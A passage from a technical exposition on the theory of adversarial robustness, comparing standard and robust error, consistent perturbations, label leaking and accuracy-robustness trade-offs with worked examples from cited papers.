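For squared loss, the error under an adversary who doesn't see the label is exactly the average of the largest (f(x') − m(x))² plus the variance of the noise. For the Bayes predictor on u and v, this is 0.09 + 0.165 = 0.255, compared with 0.323 when the adversary sees the label.

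The realistic assumption depends on where the attack comes from. Someone who sends spam knows that it is spam. If the label of a handwritten digit is the digit the writer meant, then the writer knows the label even when the mark is ambiguous, but someone who intercepts the image has to guess.

Whether the adversary sees the label makes no difference if x determines y, because an adversary who knows x (and the rule that assigns labels) also knows the label. It also makes no difference if the predictor gives the same output throughout T(x), as some Bayes predictor always does when the perturbations are consistent. When the perturbations aren't consistent, hiding the label doesn't solve the problem. With u and v, an adversary who doesn't see the label still raises the Bayes predictor's log loss from 0.499 to 0.768, above the constant forecast's 0.562.

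An attack that uses the true label can also reveal it to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a model trained on images altered by the fast gradient sign method was much more accurate on such images than on unaltered ones, an effect it calls label leaking. The attack used the true label to compute the pattern it added, so the model could learn to infer the label from the pattern. The effect vanished with attacks that did not use the true label, and the researchers recommend replacing the true label in the attack with the label to which the model assigns the highest probability.

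Robust error can't fall below standard error if x belongs to T(x), so label leaking is a weakness of that attack and not of the definition of robust error.

### When an attack is a covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs in deployment have a different distribution from the training inputs, but P(y|x) is the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shimodaira with formulating this assumption in 2000. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) contrasts it with concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes and the best predictor may change too. It studies adversaries who change the input distribution while P(y|x) stays fixed.

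Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, apply the idea to attacks on individual images. Their attack is a function of x that must preserve the correct label, and they assume noise-free labels. Under these conditions an attack only makes some inputs more common and others rarer, and reweighting can undo that. Suppose three points each have a probability of 1/16, and an attack moves two correctly classified points onto the third, which is misclassified. The third point now has a probability of 3/16, so giving it a weight of 1/3 restores its original share of the error. They use this reweighting to estimate a model's standard error from adversarial examples. If the estimate differs too much from the error on the original test images, they conclude that the model has overfitted to those images. They found no sign of this for VGG16 and ResNet50,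 two well-known image classifiers.

They leave noisy labels to future work. With noisy labels, the result depends on whether the adversary sees y. If it doesn't, and all perturbations are consistent, then every input the adversary turns into x' already had the label distribution P(y|x'), so the labels that accompany x' after the attack still follow P(y|x'). The attack changes only the frequencies of the inputs, so it is a covariate shift. If the adversary sees y, its choice of x' carries information about the label, and the labels that accompany x' no longer follow P(y|x').

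Reweighting shows the difference in the four-input example. If an adversary who doesn't see the label replaces a with a' half of the time, the probability of a' rises from 0.05 to 0.275 and that of a falls from 0.45 to 0.225. Weighting the errors on a' by 0.05/0.275 and those on a by 0.45/0.225 recovers the flawed predictor's standard error of 0.19 exactly. An adversary who sees the label and does as much damage as possible presents a' with probability 0.45 and a with probability 0.05. The weights are then 1/9 for a' and 9 for a, but the reweighted error is 0.60, because the predictor is now wrong every time it receives a or a'.

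The covariate shift also depends on consistency. An adversary who always swaps u and v, regardless of the label, causes a pure concept shift. Both inputs stay as common as before, but an input that arrives as u now has label 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, make a similar distinction for an adversary that selects data instead of altering it. They look for the subpopulation with the highest average loss among those that make up at least a given share of the data. If the adversary may select only by input, P(y|x) stays fixed within the subpopulation. If it may also select by label, the worst case is more severe unless the input determines the label. Suppose noise makes a predictor wrong 10% of the time at every input, and the subpopulation must contain at least a tenth of the data.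 An adversary that selects only by input leaves the error at 10%, but one that also selects by label can choose exactly the mistakes and raise the error to 100%. Duchi and colleagues therefore consider selection by label too pessimistic for their purposes.

This adversary is more powerful than one that sees the label but can only replace x with a member of T(x). Because it selects the data, it can pick out draws on which the predictor errs, even when the predictor gives the best possible answer everywhere.

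## Why consistent perturbations remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness

If the adversary can only replace x with consistent perturbations, one predictor has both the lowest possible standard error and the lowest possible robust error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for squared loss and for 0-1 loss in an appendix to their 2019 paper.

### The proof

Let f* be a Bayes predictor, and suppose that every T(x) contains x and otherwise only consistent perturbations of x.

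The best output at an input depends only on the label distribution there. Since P(y|x') = P(y|x) for every x' in T(x), the best output is the same throughout T(x), so f*(x') = f*(x). (Ties need some care, which comes below.)

For any pair (x, y), the loss ℓ(f*(x'), y) has the same value at every x' in T(x), so its maximum over T(x) equals its value at x. Averaging over all pairs gives L_rob(f*) = L_std(f*).

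It remains to show that no other predictor f has a lower robust error:

L_rob(f) ≥ L_std(f) ≥ L_std(f*) = L_rob(f*)

The first inequality holds because the adversary can leave x unchanged, and the second because f* has the lowest possible standard error. The equality follows from the previous step.

(In the paper, the displayed maxima over x' have f(x) inside them where f(x') is meant. Read literally, the maximum would do nothing.)

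None of the steps depends on the particular loss, so with full consistency the result holds for any loss that has a Bayes predictor. For squared loss and 0-1 loss, the weaker conditions in the same appendix are enough. In the four-input example, the Bayes predictor had an error of 0.15 with or without the adversary. The result therefore implies that none of the 16 ways of assigning the two labels to the four inputs has a robust error below 0.15.

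A corollary is that every predictor with the lowest possible robust error also has the lowest possible standard error. If g is such a predictor, then

L_std(g) ≤ L_rob(g) = L_std(f*)

and no standard error is below L_std(f*), so L_std(g) must equal it. The same reasoning covers predictors that are only close to optimal. If the robust error of g is 0.01 above the minimum, its standard error is at most 0.01 above the minimum.

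The converse fails, since a predictor can have optimal standard error without having optimal robust error. In an example from the same paper, the inputs are whole numbers, which the adversary may shift up or down by ε, and the target at a shifted input is the nearest whole number. The true function is a staircase, and the line f(x) = x crosses each stair at its whole number. If shifted inputs never occur in the data and there is no noise, the line has a standard error of zero under squared loss. But with ε = 0.2 the adversary can always make the line's prediction wrong by 0.2, so its robust error is 0.04, while the staircase has a robust error of zero.

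This also holds when the data includes a few shifted inputs. If they make up 1% of the data, the line's standard error is 0.0004 and its robust error is still 0.04. A low robust error guarantees a low standard error, but a predictor with nearly optimal standard error can have a robust error a hundred times larger.

### What the proof takes for granted

The last step of the proof uses the premise that x is in T(x), but the Bayes predictor would have the lowest robust error even without it. If the adversary chooses x' in T(x) before seeing the label, the label is still drawn from P(y|x), so the expected loss of any predictor's output f(x') is at least that of f*(x). An adversary who chooses after seeing the label can cause at least as much expected loss.

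The corollary needs the premise. In the example of photographs that mostly face left, suppose the adversary must present every photograph facing right. The predictor that is correct only on right-facing photographs then has zero robust error, which is optimal, but its standard error is still 0.9.

Under 0-1 loss, a Bayes predictor can fail to be robust when labels are tied. Suppose a handwritten mark and a slightly altered copy of it are each a 1 half of the time and a 7 half of the time. A predictor that outputs "1" on the mark and "7" on the copy has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest possible. But an adversary who sees the label can always present the version that the predictor gets wrong, so the robust error is 1. Breaking ties by a rule that depends only on the label distribution, such as choosing the smallest of the tied labels, gives a Bayes predictor that is robust. Squared loss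 and log loss avoid the problem because they have a single best output at each input.

The proof also assumes that f* is available, but in practice training searches a limited class of functions. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs cases where the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the limited class. In the simpler case, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has n coordinates, each of which equals the label with probability 0.51 and its negative with probability 0.49. The adversary may shift each coordinate by up to 1/2, and the class consists of linear classifiers, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

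Each coordinate multiplied by the label has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 (the paper prints 0.01). With 10,000 coordinates, the plain sum multiplied by the label therefore has mean 200 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the sum's sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. The attack can move the sum by 5,000, which is more than enough to flip its sign. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack completely, so the error stays at about 2%. Rounding is not linear, so this classifier is not in the linear class.

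Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed constant, however large n is, and that linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1 face a trade-off between standard and robust error. This trade-off appears with as few as three coordinates. A classifier that uses one coordinate has standard and robust errors of 0.49 each. If it takes the majority of three, its standard error falls to 0.485, but its robust error rises to 0.87 because the attack now fails only when all three coordinates are right.

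The sum is a Bayes predictor on the data, since all coordinates are equally informative. So the class has to contain a predictor that both has the lowest standard error and makes the same prediction throughout each T(x), including at perturbed inputs that never occur in the data.

In Nakkiran's other construction, robustness requires much more added complexity than a rounding step. The input contains a string of bits and a coordinate that faintly reveals the label, and the attack can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier must compute the label from the bits, and Nakkiran chooses a function of the bits that takes exponential time to compute. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but any classifier that runs in less time does little better than guessing under attack.

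Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that a limited model class explains the trade-off in real networks, because their adversarially trained network reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, both ordinary and attacked. This shows that the network can fit a finite set of images and their perturbed versions, but not quite that some setting of its weights is accurate and robust on the whole distribution, as the theorem requires.

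Finally, both errors are averages over the entire data distribution, as if data were unlimited. With a limited sample, adversarial training can raise standard error even when every perturbation is consistent.

### An example where every ball contains both labels

Without consistency, f* may change its output within T(x), so the first step of the proof fails. In the example Zhang and colleagues describe, where labels alternate between cells, the Bayes predictor has a standard error of 0 and a robust error of 1, while a predictor that always outputs "positive" has a value of 1/2 for both.

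Their paper gives 1/2 as the optimal robust error, which a short argument confirms. If the number of cells is even, we can pair each point x in a negative cell with the point x + ε in the positive cell to its right. The adversary can present x in place of either point. Whatever a predictor outputs at x is wrong for one of the two, so no predictor has a robust error below 1/2.

The pairing also shows how steep the trade-off is. If a predictor is right on both points of a pair, the adversary can swap them and make it wrong on both. If the predictor is wrong on one point, it is wrong on at least that point under attack too. Either way, its ordinary errors and its errors under attack add up to at least two per pair, so

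L_std + L_rob ≥ 1

for every predictor. A predictor with a standard error of 0.1 has a robust error of at least 0.9. No choice of function class or amount of data can change this.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The alternating cells may seem contrived because the label changes completely over a tiny distance. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives a more natural model. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

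With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless because its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

If the adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, it can subtract 0.06·y from each weak feature, which moves the mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. The weak features then have the same distribution they would have if the label were −y, and the sign of their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The adversary cannot flip the first feature, because a change of 0.06 is too small to turn +1 into −1.

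The attack moves each weak feature by at most a small fraction of its standard deviation, but it changes the label distribution drastically. A weak feature with value xᵢ adds 2ηxᵢ to the log-odds of +1 against −1. When y is +1, the 10,000 weak features together add 18 on average. The first feature adds or subtracts ln 19, or about 2.9. If x₁ is also +1, the log-odds are typically about 21 before the attack and −15 after it, so the probability of +1 falls from almost 1 to about 3 in 10 million.

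Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A standard accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a standard accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that outputs x₁ has 95% standard and robust accuracy, which meets the bound exactly.

To see where the 19 comes from, consider what a classifier does in two situations. Let u be the probability that it outputs x₁ when x₁ and the weak features come from opposite labels. Let v be the probability that it contradicts both when they come from the same label. Without an attack, the weak features always come from the true label, and x₁ disagrees with them 5% of the time, so

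standard error = 0.05u + 0.95v

After the attack, the weak features come from the wrong label. In 95% of cases x₁ is still right, and the classifier is correct with probability u. In the other 5%, x₁ is also wrong, and the classifier is correct with probability v. Its accuracy under attack is 0.95u + 0.05v, which is at most 19 times its standard error.

An input on which x₁ and the weak features disagree can arise because an attack reversed the weak features or because x₁ was wrong. The correct label is x₁ in the first case and −x₁ in the second, but the classifier must give the same answer in both because the inputs look the same.

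The bound becomes vacuous at p = 1 because the perturbations are then consistent. The first feature determines the label and the attack can't change its sign, so reversing the weak features leaves the label distribution unchanged. The classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ makes no errors, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. This fits their model. However, Nakkiran finds that linear classifiers also have a trade-off that rounding removes, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

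### When the two errors differ but don't conflict

An inconsistent perturbation can raise the robust error of the best predictor without making any other predictor preferable. Noiseless linear regression, which Raghunathan and colleagues analyze in their 2020 paper, illustrates this. The target is y = x·θ*, where θ* is the true parameter, and the loss is squared error. The predictor that uses θ* has a standard error of zero.

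Let θ* have length 1, and let T(x) be the full ℓ2 ball of radius ε = 0.1. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the prediction by δ·θ* but does not change the target. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use the general rule that a perturbation can change a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the parameter. For ℓ2 balls the dual norm is the ordinary length, so the largest change is 0.1, which the adversary achieves by moving x along θ*, and the true predictor's robust error is 0.1² = 0.01.

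That push also changes the true target by 0.1. Since there is no noise, a perturbation is consistent only if it leaves the target unchanged, which requires δ·θ* = 0. The consistent perturbations are therefore those at right angles to θ*, and under them the robust error is zero. If the inputs have 1,000 dimensions, these perturbations still span 999 dimensions.

If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, no other linear predictor has a lower robust error under the full balls than the true predictor θ*, whose robust error is 0.01. Shrinking θ* by 1% reduces the error the attack adds from 0.1 to 0.099, but it also makes the predictor miss by about 0.008 on average before any attack. The adversary can add its push to that miss, so the total error grows. The same calculation rules out every other change to the parameter, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict among linear predictors.

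In classification, accuracy and robustness may or may not conflict. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) consider two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same spherical spread. Moving x along μ changes the probability of each class, so every ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains inconsistent perturbations. They show that the best classifier against perturbations within these balls is the one that would be optimal without an adversary if each mean were closer to zero by ε.

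Consistency is sufficient to rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but not necessary. When the classes are equally common, moving their means closer together leaves the best boundary halfway between them, so the Bayes predictor also minimizes robust error even though the perturbations are inconsistent.

When one class is rarer, moving the class means closer together shifts the boundary, because the inputs become less informative and it takes a more extreme input to justify predicting the rare class. The table gives the errors, calculated from their formulas, for means at distance 1 from zero, a spread of 1 and ε = 0.5. The threshold is the position along μ above which the classifier predicts the positive class.

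| Share of the positive class | Classifier | Threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lowest error of both kinds | 0 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| 20% | Lowest standard error | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| 20% | Lowest robust error | 1.39 | 0.137 | 0.186 |

With balanced classes, the adversary nearly doubles the error, but changing the classifier doesn't help. When one class makes up 20% of the data, lowering the robust error from 0.208 to 0.186 raises the standard error by 0.025. Dobriban and colleagues also prove that for any classifier, there is a linear one that does at least as well on both errors. The conflict in the unbalanced case therefore doesn't come from considering only linear classifiers, and using a deep network wouldn't remove it.

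### A real conflict or a wrongly scored answer

Tsipras and colleagues call the trade-off in their model "an inherent trait of the data distribution itself". This is correct for L_rob with those perturbation sets, and so are the results of Zhang, Dobriban and their colleagues. Pang and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they attribute the trade-off to an "improperly defined robust error".

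Suppose we measure robust error as the largest distance between P(y|x) and the model's output anywhere in the ball around x, averaged over x. A model that outputs the true distribution everywhere then has an error equal to Pang and colleagues' constant C, which measures how much the label distribution varies within the balls. If C is zero, this model has zero error, but if C is positive, another model can get a lower error by departing from the true distribution. Pang and colleagues observed this in a one-dimensional problem where they knew P(y|x) and C was about 0.12. As they trained a small network to minimize the robust error, its outputs first approached the true distribution, then moved away from it once the error fell below about 0.12 and kept falling.

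Besides redefining the error, one can choose perturbation regions that suit the distribution. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) does this, and its ideal classifier is as accurate over those regions as the Bayes predictor is on unaltered inputs.

Whether the usual robust error, L_rob, penalizes correct answers depends on what determines the label. Suppose that x is a medical scan, y records whether a biopsy found a tumor, and a faint texture in the scan is strong evidence about y. Someone tampers with the texture in a sick patient's scan, and most untampered scans that look like the altered one come from healthy patients. "Healthy" is then the best answer under the original data distribution, but this patient still has a tumor, so that answer is a missed diagnosis. L_rob counts real mistakes in this case, and a hospital that expects tampering has good reason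 to accept lower accuracy on ordinary scans.

If the label is instead what people see in the image, the original label may no longer be correct after the perturbation. If someone has turned a 7 into a 1, training the predictor to answer "7" makes it worse. So the conflict in these examples is real when the label describes the object the input came from, but if it describes the input itself, the apparent conflict comes from scoring perturbed inputs against their original labels.

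In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that such examples don't explain the trade-off in image classifiers. They reason that perturbations in practice are meant to be imperceptible, so a person is by definition a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and with unlimited data there should be no trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues had already raised a difficulty for this argument. People are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people are insensitive to. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, such a person would be the classifier that relies on x₁, which is 95% accurate under both conditions. This classifier is robust, but there are more accurate classifiers that are fragile.

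The argument from human perception therefore depends on how closely the label is tied to perception. If annotators label the images by looking at them, a change they can't perceive can't affect their labels, so the perturbation is consistent. If the labels come from another source, such as a biopsy, details that nobody notices can still carry information about y, and an imperceptible perturbation can reverse that information.

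## Which perturbation sets can satisfy the condition

Accuracy and robustness don't conflict if every perturbation preserves P(y|x), but this condition is hard to satisfy with the usual perturbation sets. If T(x) is a ball of fixed radius around each input, the requirements on neighboring balls combine and can force P(y|x) to be the same at inputs that are far apart.

### Chains of small steps

Suppose that T(x) contains every input in the support within distance r of x. Then any two supported inputs at most r apart must have the same label distribution. The label distribution must therefore be the same at every input we can reach from x by moving through the support in steps no longer than r, including inputs outside T(x).

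If the support is a single connected piece, we can get from any input to any other in steps of at most r, however small r is. For example, if the inputs cover the interval from 0 to 1 and r = 0.01, we can get from one end to the other in a hundred steps. The condition therefore holds only if the label distribution is the same everywhere, in which case the input carries no information about the label. Raghunathan and colleagues note the equivalent fact about the example with alternating cells, that any predictor that is constant on each perturbation set is constant everywhere.

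Gaps in the support can break the chain of perturbations that links one input to another. Suppose the inputs fill the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, with label 0 on the left interval and label 1 on the right. If the maximum perturbation size r is below 0.2, no perturbation crosses the gap and the condition holds. At r = 0.2, the condition fails because the adversary can move an input from 0.4 to 0.6, where the label is different.

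The argument needs the label distributions to be exactly equal, and a perturbation set can miss this condition by very little. If P(y = 1|x) = x for x from 0 to 1, a perturbation of at most 0.01 changes the probability by at most 0.01, so the constant that Pang and colleagues use to measure inconsistency is only 0.01. The most likely label changes only at x = 0.5, so the adversary can change it only for the 2% of inputs within 0.01 of that point.

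### Shared midpoints

Attacks can usually choose any input within distance r of the original, including inputs outside the support. If two supported inputs are at most 2r apart, their midpoint is within r of both and so belongs to both perturbation sets. Both inputs must then have the same label distribution as the midpoint, and therefore as each other. Supported inputs with different label distributions must therefore be more than 2r apart, not just more than r.

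For example, suppose the only inputs are 0, which always has label 0, and 1, which always has label 1. With r = 0.4, the balls run from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, so they don't overlap. With r = 0.6, both balls contain 0.5, so if the two inputs are equally common, no predictor has a robust error below 1/2, as with the alternating cells. If T(x) contained only supported inputs, a radius of 0.6 wouldn't force any error, because the adversary couldn't get from 0 to 1.

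When labels are noiseless, a predictor can also be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution r-separated if its classes are at least 2r apart, and they construct a predictor that outputs the class with the member nearest to the input. An input that the adversary moves by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the output doesn't change. If two classes are exactly 2r apart, the midpoint between them is equally close to both. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) avoids this tie by requiring a separation of more than 2r. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured large enough gaps in several image datasets, but they acknowledge that a finite set of images doesn't show how close the classes' supports are.

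### Inputs that never occur

If the only inputs are 0 and 1, P(y|x') is undefined at x' = 0.3, because a conditional probability is a joint probability divided by a marginal one, and here both are zero. Any value fits the data distribution equally well, so the distribution doesn't determine whether moving from 0 to 0.3 is consistent. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, raise the related practical problem that a perturbed point may lie outside the support, where we may have no access to its true label.

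We could assign each unsupported x' the label distribution of the supported inputs within r of it. This works exactly when those inputs all have the same label distribution. At r = 0.6, no distribution at 0.5 matches both neighbors, so the midpoint argument holds whatever distributions we assign to unsupported inputs. When the assignment does work, it makes the condition true by definition and gives no information about x'.

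The problem does not arise if every perturbed input has positive probability, as in the staircase construction from the 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues. A constructed example can assume this, but the assumption is hard to defend for photographs because a camera is very unlikely to produce the pixel pattern of a particular attack. Even if such images occur with some minute probability, no dataset will contain enough of them to estimate their labels.

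Another solution is to restrict T(x) to the support, so that P(y|x') is well defined for every allowed perturbation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) does this for rotations and shifts. However, robust error then no longer covers inputs that only an attacker would create, which are often the ones we are worried about.

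We can also define P(y|x') by how people would label x', since a person can label even an image that no camera would produce. Consistency is then a claim about people's answers, which experiments can test. This definition doesn't work when the label comes from a biopsy, because an altered scan that matches no patient has no tissue to examine. In theoretical work, a formula can replace the human labeler. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) assumes a linear rule, which gives a target for every input. It allows only perturbations orthogonal to the rule's parameter vector, so the target doesn't change.

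### Disjoint sets and orbits

Chains form because balls overlap without coinciding. If x' is in the ball around x, the ball around x' contains some inputs that the ball around x doesn't. If we instead divide the inputs into disjoint sets and let T(x) be the set that contains x, all inputs in a set have the same perturbation set and a chain can never leave it. The condition then only requires the label distribution to be constant within each set. The sets {a, a'} and {b, b'} in the four-input example have this structure. Disjoint sets aren't necessary, since perturbations orthogonal to the weight vector of a linear rule produce overlapping sets whose chains all stay on a plane where the target is constant.

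The disjoint sets can come from a group of transformations, which is a collection that contains the reverse of each member and the combined effect of any two. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) defines the orbit of an input as the set of everything these transformations can turn it into. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit. For horizontal flips, each orbit consists of an image and its mirror image.

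With rotations, a whole orbit is often too large. The orbit of a handwritten 6 includes the upside-down version, which is a 9. Limiting rotations to 30 degrees from the image's current angle doesn't solve this if digits occur at every angle, because six such rotations still turn a 6 into a 9. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml therefore use a fixed part of each orbit, for example all versions of the 6 within 15 degrees of upright. An image that already leans 15 degrees left can then be rotated up to 30 degrees right, but no further left.

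Someone who tests a predictor usually doesn't know where an image lies in its set. To cover the whole set, they have to try rotations of up to 30 degrees in both directions, which will sometimes tilt a digit by 45 degrees. If the search is exhaustive, the robust error measured this way is an upper bound on the robust error over the true sets. Choosing the right range requires knowledge of the task, and Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml suggest finding the range of angles over which people take roughly the same time to label images correctly.

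They prove that consistency removes the conflict for these sets too, and add a partial converse. If each set lies within the support and the loss meets a further condition, every predictor with the lowest standard error must give the same output throughout each set. The straight line that had zero standard error and a positive robust error falls outside this result only because the shifted inputs were not in the support.

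The experiments broadly agree with the theory. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that naturally vary in orientation, adversarial training against rotations and shifts raised standard accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0% and accuracy under attack from 18.9% to 90.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same method lowered standard accuracy slightly, from 92.1% to 91.8%. This small drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

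### When only a few inputs are near the boundary

Ordinary balls may be unable to satisfy exact consistency, but exact consistency may also be unnecessary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, measure how far a distribution with two labels is from satisfying it. They take a Bayes predictor f* and extend it beyond the support by giving each point the label of the nearer class region. The margin area at radius r is the set of inputs within distance r of a point that f* labels differently, and the margin rate Φ(r) is its probability.

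Their first theorem says that if Φ(r) ≤ ε, then f* has a robust error within ε of the lowest possible, and every predictor g with the lowest robust error has a standard error within ε of the lowest possible. Under 0-1 loss, the adversary can only add errors to f* inside the margin area, so

L_std(g) ≤ L_rob(g) ≤ L_rob(f*) ≤ L_std(f*) + ε

Both claims follow from this chain and the fact that no robust error is below L_std(f*).

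Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 below 0.5 and label 1 above. The support is connected, so no positive radius is consistent. But with r = 0.01, the margin area runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and has probability 0.02, so neither error can be more than 0.02 above its minimum. A predictor that switches anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51 has the lowest possible robust error, 0.02, while its standard error ranges from 0 to 0.01. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives other examples in which equally robust predictors differ in standard error, and suggests that choosing carefully among them could reduce the trade-off. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) proves that, within a bounded region, the boundary of a predictor with the lowest robust error gets arbitrarily close to those of the Bayes predictors as the radius shrinks.

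If labels are noiseless, the theorem also implies that f* and g disagree on a random input with probability at most ε. With noisy labels they can disagree far more often, because predicting the less likely label adds little error when the two labels are almost equally likely. In an example from Chowdhury and Urner, the inputs fill two separate rectangles that sit side by side, each two units high. Label 1 has probability 0.51 in the upper halves and 0.49 in the lower halves. The Bayes predictor separates upper from lower and has a standard error of 0.49. Once the radius exceeds about 0.02, a predictor that separates left from right has a lower robust error. Its standard error is 0.50, only 0.01 higher, yet it disagrees with the Bayes predictor on half of the inputs.

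Even with noiseless labels, the Bayes predictor can stop minimizing robust error when the radius is slightly above what the theorem allows. Suppose inputs at 0 and 1 are equally common and the Bayes predictor switches at 0.5. Its robust error is 0 at r = 0.5, if the ball excludes its edge, and 1 at r = 0.51. At the larger radius, a constant predictor has the lowest possible robust error, 1/2, and disagrees with the Bayes predictor on half of the data. Chowdhury and Urner state that the optimal predictors *must* disagree this much at every radius above 0.5, but that claim is too strong for the two-point construction their proof uses. At r = 0.6, a predictor that switches at 0.8 is right on both inputs and also has a robust error of 1/2. The disagreement becomes unavoidable only when r exceeds 1 and the adversary can move one input onto the other.

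### Regions that vary from input to input

A single radius for the whole input space can be no larger than the closest points with different labels allow. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four points in the plane. On the left, points at heights 0.9 and 1.1 have different labels, so the radius can't exceed 0.1. On the right, the heights are 0.9 and 2, which would allow a radius of 0.55. But a predictor that switches labels at height 1 everywhere is already optimal for r = 0.1, so moving its boundary further from the lower point on the right would not reduce the robust error.

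The adaptive robust loss lets the radius vary with x. A predictor's loss at (x, y) is 1 if it gets x wrong or if the Bayes predictor f* keeps its label constant on a larger ball around x than the predictor does, and 0 otherwise. The second condition never holds for f* itself, so its adaptive robust error equals its standard error, which removes the conflict between standard and robust error.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, replaces the balls with regions of other shapes. Outside the support, its ideal predictor uses the Bayes label of the nearest supported input. The perturbation region V_x of an input x contains every point closer to x than to any supported input with a different (or tied) most likely label. For the two intervals with a gap between 0.4 and 0.6, the region of 0.4 contains everything below 0.5, and the region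 of 0 contains everything below 0.3. Both regions extend without limit to the left because no inputs with the other label lie in that direction. Full balls of a fixed radius would need a radius below 0.1.

On these regions, the ideal predictor's robust accuracy equals the Bayes predictor's ordinary accuracy. Any x' in V_x is closer to x than to any input with another label, so the supported input nearest to x' has the same label as x. The predictor's output is therefore the same throughout V_x, and perturbations within V_x do not reduce its accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no predictor can achieve this accuracy on regions that are strictly larger around every input, although one may do so on regions that are larger around only some inputs.

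Both constructions preserve only the most likely label, which is enough for 0-1 loss but not for log loss. Their main drawback is that they depend on the distribution we are trying to learn. If we knew the Bayes predictor and the support, we could write down the ideal predictor without training anything. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri say that their regions are not computable in practice, but they show that some familiar methods approach the ideal predictor as data accumulate. One is the nearest-neighbor rule, which takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to an input. For ordinary accuracy, k has to grow without limit while becoming a vanishing share of the sample size n. For robustness on the regions, k also has to grow faster than log n, because the vote must be correct at every point of a region at once.

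In a simulation with 20% label noise, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared two methods that give nearby training examples more weight. When the weights fell exponentially with distance, robust accuracy on shrunken versions of the regions approached 80%, the best possible. When the weights fell more slowly, ordinary accuracy was still good, but robust accuracy dropped as the regions grew. They could run this test only because they had designed the distribution. They used just three trials of 20 test points.

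Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius of the ball around each training example as a constant c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels never overlap. They then add random points from these balls to the training data. On one synthetic dataset, this reduced a small network's standard error from 10.4% to 3.8%, while balls with a fixed radius of 2 raised it to 20.8%. These experiments used c = 2/3, which is too large to rule out overlap. They also prove that a nearest-neighbor rule trained on such data becomes accurate when labels are noiseless, but the number of examples required for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is useless for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

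The estimated radius can be wrong in either direction. A sample may not include the closest input with another label, which makes the ball too large, and a single mislabeled example nearby can shrink the ball to almost nothing.

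## Other definitions of robust error and when they agree

Robust error as used so far compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the label that came with the original input, but other researchers define it using a different comparison. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing these definitions can produce claims that only appear contradictory.

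### Four ways to count a successful attack

Let h be the predictor, and suppose each input x has a single true label c(x). An adversary replaces x with some x' in T(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x') with:

- Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if h(x') ≠ h(x), whether or not either prediction is right.
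- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if h(x') ≠ c(x), so the predictor has to recover the label of the original input.
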